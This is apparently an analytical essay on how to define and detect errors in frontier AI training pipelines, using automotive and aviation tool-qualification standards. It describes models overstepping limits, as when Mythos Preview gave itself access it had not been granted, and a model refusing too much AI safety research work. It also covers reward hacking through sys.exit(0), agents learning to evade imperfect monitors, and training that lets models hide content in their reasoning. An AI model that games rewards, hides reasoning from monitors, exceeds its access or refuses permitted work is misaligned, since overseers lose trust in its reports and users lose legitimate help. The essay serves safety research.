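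This view seems to reward vagueness, because a developer who decides nothing in advance can never depart from a plan and so would never make an error. Defenders can answer that such a developer made a management mistake instead, before training began. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If Anthropic had written such a document for Opus 4, the exposure would have been either a recorded decision or a departure from one. Like the written algorithm, the document has to exist before the run.

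A training plan can also be wrong for its purpose. Developers leave a model's reasoning out of the reward so that the reasoning remains informative. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI's researchers treat this as an imperfect sign that monitoring will get harder. Such effects can also pass from one model to another. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. According to Anthropic, the earliest models in this sequence had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

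Redwood Research thinks these influences may well matter more than the small share of episodes that OpenAI accidentally graded, and warns against focusing too much on the accidents. A run could therefore follow its plan in every episode and still produce a model whose reasoning is hard to monitor. The developers would then need a better plan, even though the run contained no error.

### What it would have taken to notice

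A clear plan gives engineers something they can check. Whether the reasoning is in the grader's input is a yes-or-no question, which anyone can answer by reading the input. Redwood Research suggests looking at 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives. If a share p of all episodes is affected, the probability that at least one turns up in the sample is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>100</sup>. For the three technical errors with a published share, this gives:

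| Training run | Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | Less than 0.01% | Less than 1% |

The person reading the samples also has to know that the reasoning should not be there, a condition Redwood attaches to its own estimate. An inspector who had never heard of the policy would see nothing wrong with a grader's input that contained the model's full transcript.

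Redwood Research also describes a large-scale test in which engineers could take finished episodes, change only the reasoning, and see whether the score changes. The requirement that the score stay the same is a metamorphic relation that follows directly from the plan. If the reward code only runs tests on a program, any change in the score is a violation. Language-model graders are noisier. In its review of OpenAI's evidence, Redwood Research notes that two graders with slightly different instructions might plausibly disagree 3% of the time, which would be enough to hide a 1% influence from the reasoning. Engineers can avoid this problem by reading the grader's input.

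Redwood estimates that someone at Anthropic could have noticed the fault in a few hours when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a process to catch faulty environments before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It acknowledges that it is speculating about the cause, and suggests that many groups may have built environments in parallel with nobody responsible for checking all of them. Redwood worries less about the harm to current models than about what the incidents imply for later ones, because developers who cannot ensure that training goes as planned cannot fully trust their safety tests either. It also concedes that Anthropic's risk report relies little on monitoring the reasoning, and that the company probably takes more care with the central parts of its safety plan.

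Anthropic does not believe that the errors it found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes pose significant risks for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but it concedes that the same level of care would not be enough for more powerful future models.

In the post that criticized Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI's scan then found the same kind of fault in its own training. Redwood reviewed OpenAI's investigation, mostly agreed that the damage was probably small, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of its added concern. The remaining concern is about effects too rare to measure. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered the reward only in those, the penalty would apply to 15 in every million episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. (Redwood's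 post gives ten times that figure, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model might then learn to stop mentioning the wish without any change in its monitoring score. Redwood puts the chance of an outcome of this general kind at perhaps 3%.

OpenAI can tell from its records whether its pipeline departed from the plan, even if nobody ever finds out whether the departure changed the model.

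### Published behavior specifications as the reference

Users care more about what a model does than about what its reward code could read. On a wider view, any unwanted behavior of the trained model is an error of the pipeline. Such errors would be judged against a description of the wanted behavior, which some companies publish. OpenAI has had its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the constitution in roughly this way in its risk update, which covers model actions that are contrary to it "or otherwise expected to be self-evidently undesirable". The second phrase is needed because no document lists everything a model shouldn't do.

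Comparing a model's behavior with a specification can reveal problems that comparing its training with the plan would miss. Anthropic found that a recent model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Its engineers traced the refusals to an imbalance between several existing datasets meant to teach safe behavior to agents. The model had learned to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features, and it would have done so even if the pipeline had loaded exactly the planned data. The engineers showed that these features caused refusals, then corrected the balance without adding any examples about safety research. Anthropic gives refusals as an example of a problem that comes from the mixture of training data, even though each piece may look harmless on its own.

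However, a behavior specification is less exact than the definition of a programming language. The C standard determines what Bagnara's function must return for n = 3, but the Model Spec and the constitution permit many answers to most questions and leave a good deal to judgment, so two careful readers may disagree about whether a particular answer complies. Models' outputs are also partly random. A single wrong translation shows that a compiler has a bug, but if a model breaks a rule once in 100,000 conversations, the specification does not settle whether the pipeline that produced the model has failed.

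Whether an action is unwanted can also depend on the instructions. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that a certain way of cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as a rule breaker and then misbehave elsewhere. When Anthropic tested its training monitor, the monitor failed to flag one known cheat because such a prompt had described it as allowed. It is debatable whether the monitor was wrong.

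Companies also knowingly leave some unwanted behavior in place. Anthropic's example is whistleblowing, where a model reports apparent wrongdoing on its own initiative. The company has chosen not to train against this until it understands the cause well enough. As with a small variation in the loss that they have decided to tolerate, developers now know about the behavior but would still rather not have it.

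### A coding task with a way out

When a model misbehaves, the cause may be a mistake in the code, a badly chosen objective, or a limit of the training method. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* includes an example that can illustrate all three. In its coding environments, a model writes a program and the environment runs tests on it. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, which is conventionally 0 for success. In a form of what researchers call reward hacking, a model can write `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the whole process before the tests have compared any results. The reward code then reads the 0 and gives full reward for a problem the model has not solved.

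Suppose a company found a product model doing this. If the design required the reward code to confirm that every test had finished, and a programmer forgot to write that check, the error would be in the implementation. If the design itself defined success as an exit code of 0, the error would be in the objective. In that case the programmer would have followed the design, so reviewing the code against it would find no mistake, and the engineers would have to change the design.

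Suppose the developers had repaired the reward code before training, so that the model earned rewards only for real solutions. The model might still cheat in an unfamiliar kind of task after its release, even though neither the code nor the scoring rule was wrong for the training tasks. The training method cannot guarantee that good behavior in one set of situations carries over to all others.

In the actual study, the researchers deliberately built the loophole into their environments to see what models would learn from it, so it was not an error. A company that copied the same environment into its production pipeline would be training its model to cheat.

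Errors in the objective are hard to find because the objective has to be compared with what the developers wanted, which they may never have written down in full. Anthropic checks its environments before training and repaired many this way, but some faulty ones got through. In a separate test, Anthropic's monitoring program detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to treat them as severe. It did not reliably detect models that completed only the graded part of a task, which is hard to distinguish from efficient work without knowing why the task was set.

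It can also be unclear whether to blame the objective or the method. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes agents that earn rewards for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. For example, an agent might complete 50% of its missions if it obeys the rule and 90% if it breaks it. Each success is worth 1, each detected violation costs 1, and the monitor detects 20% of violations. On average, the agent then earns

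Obeying: 0.5

Breaking the rule: 0.9 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.7

Training favors the violation. Raising the penalty to 3 lowers the second figure to 0.3, which seems to solve the problem. But if the agent learns to avoid detection until the monitor catches only 10% of violations, the figure rises to 0.6, and breaking the rule again earns more reward than following it. Baum blames the reliance on reward optimization, and argues that better monitors help without removing this underlying problem. One could also call the penalty an error in the objective, since a larger one would have worked.

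Telling the model what the developers want may not be enough either. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about the weaknesses in a coding environment and explicitly asked them not to exploit those weaknesses. The models still learned to exploit them during reinforcement learning.

Real errors often have more than one cause. During early use inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview sometimes took drastic action to get around obstacles, such as giving itself access it had not been granted. Anthropic believes this was mainly accidental misgeneralization, because training had covered too few situations of this kind. It adds that training had sometimes rewarded similar behavior, and that mistakes in building the training environments may have contributed.

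Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model. If such a method works on production runs, developers could measure how much of an unwanted behavior came from a particular environment. They would still have to decide whether that environment was faulty or had worked as designed.

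### Whether every flaw in a model is a tool error

The main objection to the wider view is that it makes every flaw in a model a tool error. Every frontier model does something its developers do not want, so every training pipeline would always be in error, and engineers would learn little about the pipeline from finding another unwanted answer. They need the narrower meaning to know what to repair, because a programmer can fix a settings file in a minute, but nobody may know how to fix a limit of the method. In ordinary tool qualification, if a programmer enters the wrong formula for braking distance and the compiler translates it faithfully, the car is unsafe, but engineers blame the formula and rightly keep trusting the compiler.

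People who favor the wider view reply that safety is about behavior, and that someone injured by a car is no better off because the compiler was correct. That alone does not answer the objection, since engineers can take an unsafe formula seriously without calling it a compiler error. But the comparison with a compiler has a weakness, because braking formulas are written in documents and source code, where a colleague can review them before the compiler runs. No one writes down the rules by which a trained model decides what to do. The training pipeline produces those rules, so it does part of the programmer's job as well as the compiler's, and checking only its translation would leave the rules unexamined.

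Developers have to examine the model's behavior, and they also need a separate term for a pipeline that didn't follow their plan. The car industry had a similar problem with driver assistance systems and wrote a second standard to address it.

### Malfunctions and insufficiencies in ISO 21448

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, which includes any behaviour that departs from the design intent. But an automatic braking system can be dangerous even when every circuit and line of code works as designed. For example, its camera may fail to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, published in 2022, covers hazards like this.

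The standard calls the cause of such a hazard a functional insufficiency and distinguishes two types. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, as with the camera. An insufficiency of specification is an incomplete or unsuitable description of what the system should do. For example, the designers may have required the car to brake for pedestrians without considering people in wheelchairs. Either insufficiency can remain harmless for years until a triggering condition occurs, such as the white trailer under a bright sky. Engineers are therefore supposed to test the hazardous situations they know and look for ones they have not yet thought of.

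ISO 21448 applies to functions of a vehicle, and a training pipeline is a tool, so the standard cannot simply be applied to it. (ISO/PAS 8800 addresses AI in vehicles more directly.) As an analogy, though, its categories fit most of the cases above:

| Case | Relation to the design | Category by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code reads reasoning against a stated policy | Departs from it | Malfunction |
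| The program drops a dataset that the plan lists | Departs from it | Malfunction |
| The design defines success as an exit code of 0 | Follows a design that misses the goal | Insufficiency of specification |
| The model cheats in situations unlike its training | Follows the design | Performance insufficiency |

These categories let developers treat bad behavior as a safety problem without declaring that the pipeline malfunctioned. They also answer the objection that a developer without a plan could never make an error. Nobody had clearly decided whether Opus 4's reward could depend on its reasoning, so the exposure was not a malfunction. But an incomplete specification is an insufficiency, which the developers would have had to address just as they would a bug.

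## What a tool-qualification argument can say without a specified output

ISO 21448 is about the finished function. Clause 11 of ISO 26262 is narrower and deals with how confident a tool's users can be of preventing or detecting "a malfunction and its corresponding erroneous output". If a training pipeline's output is the file of weights, this phrase has no clear meaning, because nobody can say which weights would be erroneous. But each stage of the pipeline also produces an output, and for most stages somebody can say what that output should be.

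### A definition for each stage

This suggests redefining a training-tool error as a difference, larger than a stated tolerance, between what one stage of the pipeline produced and what a reference requires for the same inputs. The developers have to name the reference and the tolerance before the run. They also have to explain why a fault in the stage could not have affected the reference too. The malfunction is whatever caused the difference, such as a bug or a defective chip.

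Amazon's engineers already follow nearly the same rule in Plumbline, where no reference may come from the code under test. The table applies the definition to some of the stages that Wen and colleagues check, as well as to a reward grader's input and a single GPU's arithmetic.

| Stage | Reference | Tolerance | Why the reference is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning conversations into tokens and labels | Official template and tokenizer | None | The model's developer wrote them, not the framework's programmers |
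| Restoring a checkpoint | The state at the save | None | It existed before the loading code ran |
| Assembling the grader's input | The training plan | None | People wrote it before the run |
| One GPU's arithmetic | A replay on another GPU | None, with a fixed order of operations | The chip is different, though the software is the same |
| One training step | The model's own code, in 32-bit arithmetic on a CPU | Four times the noise | It shares no GPU code with the framework |
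| A whole run | The recipe, plus a requirement of stability | No target value exists | The recipe predates the run |

Tokenization and checkpointing have one correct output, so any difference from it is an error. A training step has a range of correct outputs, because two correct programs can round differently, and the tolerance sets the width of that range. A whole run has no correct output. Engineers can check that it used the planned data and learning rates and that its loss did not diverge, but very different weights could still pass these checks.

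A company that trains a new frontier model has no official template from someone else. It can still use Wen and colleagues' requirement for this stage, which is that each conversation should have the same form in training as it will when the finished model is in use. To check this, the company can compare its training data with the text that its serving software produces. That text is an independent reference if a different team wrote the serving software.

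The definition gives sensible results in some difficult cases. When the GLM-5.3-Flash run lost its step count, the error was in restoring the checkpoint. The later updates followed correctly from the wrong count, so the definition places the error in the code that engineers need to repair. The two Mistral models that differed only in their seed disagreed on more than half of the MathQA questions, but neither need contain an error, because every stage of both runs could have matched its reference.

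The worst gradient that Ma and colleagues measured on a defective node differed from the healthy one by 5.1% of its size. A step check with a tolerance of 8% would probably pass it, but a bit-for-bit replay of the same step would not. Whether the step counts as an error therefore depends on the reference, and anyone making a qualification argument has to state which one they use.

Showing that each stage is correct also doesn't show that the final weights are correct. Training can enlarge a permitted difference until two runs end with weights that are far apart, so a tolerance for single steps does not give a tolerance for the final weights. Engineers can only claim that these weights came from this data and recipe through stages that met their references.

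Even that claim must be extrapolated from the tested steps to hundreds of thousands of untested ones. Of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found, nine depended on the length of the training texts, and all nine first appeared in whole runs. In one case, a run on texts of up to 67,877 tokens exhausted the GPUs' memory at the second step. A whole run is therefore worth checking even though it has no correct output.

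A missing reference should count against the claim. In clause 11's terms, a stage without a reference would be TD3 unless a later check covers it.

### What AI-specific standards ask of training tools

The car industry's AI standard is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its clause 15 covers confidence in AI development frameworks and in the other software tools that developers use to build models. For frameworks, it adapts the approach of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on AI in safety functions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that the standard moves the focus of safety from the implementation to the data and tooling. However, the standard excludes specific guidelines for software tools that themselves use AI methods, which is a notable gap for pipelines in which a language model grades another model's answers.

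Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives a worked example of a safety argument for a traffic sign detector. The argument relies mostly on tests of the trained model. One requirement is that the model correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 meters. The example has no section on training tools. If a bug in the training pipeline lowered the detection rate from 98% to 96%, the model would still meet the requirement, and an engineer who followed the example would have no reason to call the bug an error. ISO treats confidence in training tools as a separate question, but neither the standard's introduction nor Hawkins's example defines what an error in such a tool would be.

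The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. In objective LM-03, EASA tells applicants to document what credit they seek from the training environment and to qualify the environment accordingly. Taking credit means relying on a tool's work as part of the safety evidence. EASA suggests ways to meet most of the neighboring objectives but none for LM-03, where it also does not define an error in a training tool.

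Other objectives in the same guidance would supply some of the missing references. Applicants must document the learning algorithm, the loss function, how they set the initial weights and the other settings, and record the loss curves, but EASA doesn't connect these records with LM-03. It also asks for evidence that training is reproducible, but mainly in the statistical sense that the chosen type of model should not vary too much, which is a far weaker requirement than exact replay.

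The remaining objectives mostly concern the trained model's performance, stability and robustness. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that applicants need to qualify the training environment only if they claim credit for it, and that the preferred approach is to rely on it as little as possible. EASA's guidance therefore relies mostly on tests of the model.

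EASA (2026) proposed an Issue 03 of that guidance that adds reinforcement learning, and took comments until August 12. In November 2025, EASA separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a second proposal was to follow in 2026.

SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a joint aviation standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, gives December 31, 2026 as the target publication date, about six months later than the group had planned. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the first issue will cover only models that learn from labeled examples (supervised learning) and do not change after release. It will therefore not cover reinforcement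 learning, a stage that most frontier models go through, though the group plans to publish an analysis of it in June 2027. The first issue also excludes aviation's two most critical assurance levels.

The presentation takes what it calls a performance-based approach, in which a deployed model is qualified if it is correct and not otherwise. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a verification process in which engineers check the datasets, the descriptions of data processing and the trained model against their requirements, to detect errors introduced during development. For data, this comes close to checking each stage against a reference. For training itself, the evidence is again the trained model's behavior, and neither account defines a training-tool error. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would put even more weight on the model, because it is concerned that the draft emphasizes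 development processes over evaluation of what developers deploy.

### A loss mask without the end of the reply

The loss mask of GLM-5.3-Flash shows how much a tool's rating can depend on the reference. A loss mask is a list of ones and zeros marking which tokens count toward the loss. When developers fine-tune a model on conversations, the mask usually includes the assistant's replies and leaves out the user's questions. Each reply ends with a special token, and the software running the finished model stops generating text when the model produces that token.

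Wen and colleagues found a case where one framework left out the token that marks the end of a reply, so training covered everything in the reply except its end. The released model could presumably already stop, so the harm would depend on how much the additional training weakened that ability.

Suppose a carmaker uses the framework to fine-tune the model to turn fault codes into driver warnings, and the display shows a warning only once the reply is complete. An overlong reply delays the warning. The malfunction can therefore introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car, so the tool impact is TI2.

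The detection class depends on what the carmaker compares. Plumbline's data check runs every conversation in its test datasets through the framework's data code on an ordinary processor, then compares the resulting tokens and labels with those built from the official template. The missing label shows up in the first conversation, before any training. TD1 is a reasonable rating if the carmaker runs the check on its own data. The carmaker should also test the check by inserting a fault, such as deleting a label.

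A loss curve would reveal almost nothing. Take a reply with 200 ordinary tokens that have a mean loss of 1.0, and an end token that the model predicts with a probability of 90%, for a loss of about 0.1:

With the end token: (200 × 1.0 + 0.1) / 201 ≈ 0.996

Without it: 200 × 1.0 / 200 = 1.000

The two values differ by less than half a percent. If training then reduced the probability of stopping to 5%, the end token's loss would rise to about 3.0 and the correct average to 1.010. The faulty pipeline would still report 1.000, because it leaves that token out of the average. A carmaker that relied on the loss curve to detect this fault would have to choose TD3.

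Wen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They found 12 problems in which tokens or loss masks differed from the official release. Eleven were silent, and checks that compare one stage with its reference found each of them first. This count slightly favors these checks over loss curves, because the data check runs before training starts.

Tests of the model's behavior fall in between. A multiple-choice test that scores only the chosen letter would miss the fault, as would one that cuts off every reply at a fixed length without recording that it did. Tests that let the model finish could catch it. If 5% of replies run on, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one, but if only 0.1% do, the chance is 9.5%. TD2 seems fair for a broad set of tests by people who were not looking for this fault.

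| Reference for the check | Detection | Level | Qualification needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official template, for every conversation | TD1 | TCL1 | No |
| Behavior tests with complete replies | TD2 | TCL2 | Yes |
| Loss curve | TD3 | TCL3 | Yes |

Another team might rate the tests differently, since choosing between high and medium confidence takes judgment. The ratings also apply only to this malfunction. A perfect check of the loss mask would not detect a defective GPU, and the pipeline as a whole should get no better rating than the one for its least detectable fault.

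### Whether tests of the model make qualification unnecessary

The main objection is that developers could test the finished model instead. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". ISO 26262 similarly exempts a tool whose errors later checks will catch. On this reasoning, any harmful error in the training pipeline will show up in the model's behavior, and the harmless ones don't matter.

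This argument is convincing for narrow functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The FAA and the company agreed on what evidence would satisfy existing rules. Engineers can presumably compare the network with the old algorithm over the whole range of flight conditions, and the pilot still makes the decision.

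Full verification of a general-purpose model is much harder. For ordinary software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that this measure loses its value for neural networks, where a single test can reach 100% coverage because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

Statistical theory offers some guarantees about inputs that nobody has tested, but they are weak. EASA's Issue 02 gives a standard bound on how much a model's error rate in use can exceed its error rate on the training data:

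gap < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. If d and n are both one million and δ is 5%, the bound is 0.83, so the error rate could be up to 83 percentage points higher in use than on the training examples. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA notes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks.

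A separate test set gives a better bound, which doesn't depend on the model's size. To show with 95% confidence that a particular failure occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations, testers need about 300,000 conversations without that failure. An automatic judge could review that many. But the conversations also have to resemble those of future users, who may ask a general-purpose model about anything.

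Some pipeline faults also damage the evidence that the tests rely on. After the accidental penalty in Google's small training run, the model left more of its shortcuts out of its reasoning. A safety test that reads the reasoning to find shortcuts would then miss more of them, so the model could look safer than it is. A faulty data filter could also let test questions into the training data, although EASA requires that the two sets share no data points. The model's score may then rise because it has already seen the answers. In both cases, the verification depends on the tool, so it fails EASA's independence condition.

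It is unclear how often thorough tests would miss a pipeline fault. Plumbline's checks of complete runs missed many silent problems, but those checks examined how training went, not how the model behaved. Wen and colleagues do not report how many of these problems a good set of behavior tests would have caught.

People who favor testing can answer that checks on the pipeline are incomplete too, and that a pipeline without errors can still produce a model that behaves badly. Developers need the tests in any case. Developers can replace damaged evidence with better evidence, for example by looking for shortcuts in records of what the model did, or by writing new test questions after training ends. An hour spent on such work might reveal more problems than an hour spent qualifying the pipeline.

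Qualification cannot replace tests, but testers can replace damaged evidence only if they suspect the damage. Anthropic's reward code had read the reasoning of at least two earlier models before anyone noticed. A check of the grader's input would have given the company a reason to distrust what it read in those models' reasoning.

EASA's idea of credit suggests which stages of the pipeline need qualification. A developer whose safety argument relies on a model's reasoning also relies on the reward code not having read that reasoning, and so takes credit for that stage. The same applies to the filter that keeps test questions out of the training data. Those stages need either qualification or a check good enough for TD1. A developer who takes no credit for the pipeline can leave it unqualified, but must then show in another way that the reasoning and the test questions are sound evidence.

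### Eight faults and six reference points

A qualification argument has to name its references because the same fault can count as an error against one reference but not another. The table assumes that the developers wrote down their algorithm and training plan before the run, and that any exact replay uses sound hardware. "Depends" means that the result depends on the tolerance, the wording or the choice of comparison. For example, comparison with a reference program would reveal the repeated seeds in SmolLM3 only if that program generated its own initial weights. If both programs started from the same weights, as in TTrace, their results would match.

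| Fault | Exact replay | Intended algorithm | Reference implementation | Expected loss curve | Known rules | Training plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective GPU during pre-training | Yes | Yes | Depends | No | Depends | No |
| Step count lost at a restart (GLM-5.3-Flash) | No | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss averaged over small batches | No | Yes | Depends | Depends | Yes | No |
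| Updates lost in bf16 rounding | No | Depends | Yes | No | Depends | No |
| LayerNorm copies that drifted apart (BLOOM) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same random seed on every GPU (SmolLM3) | No | Yes | Depends | Depends | Yes | No |
| End-of-reply token left out of the loss (GLM-5.3-Flash) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Depends | Yes |
| Reward code that read the model's reasoning | No | No | No | No | Depends | Yes |
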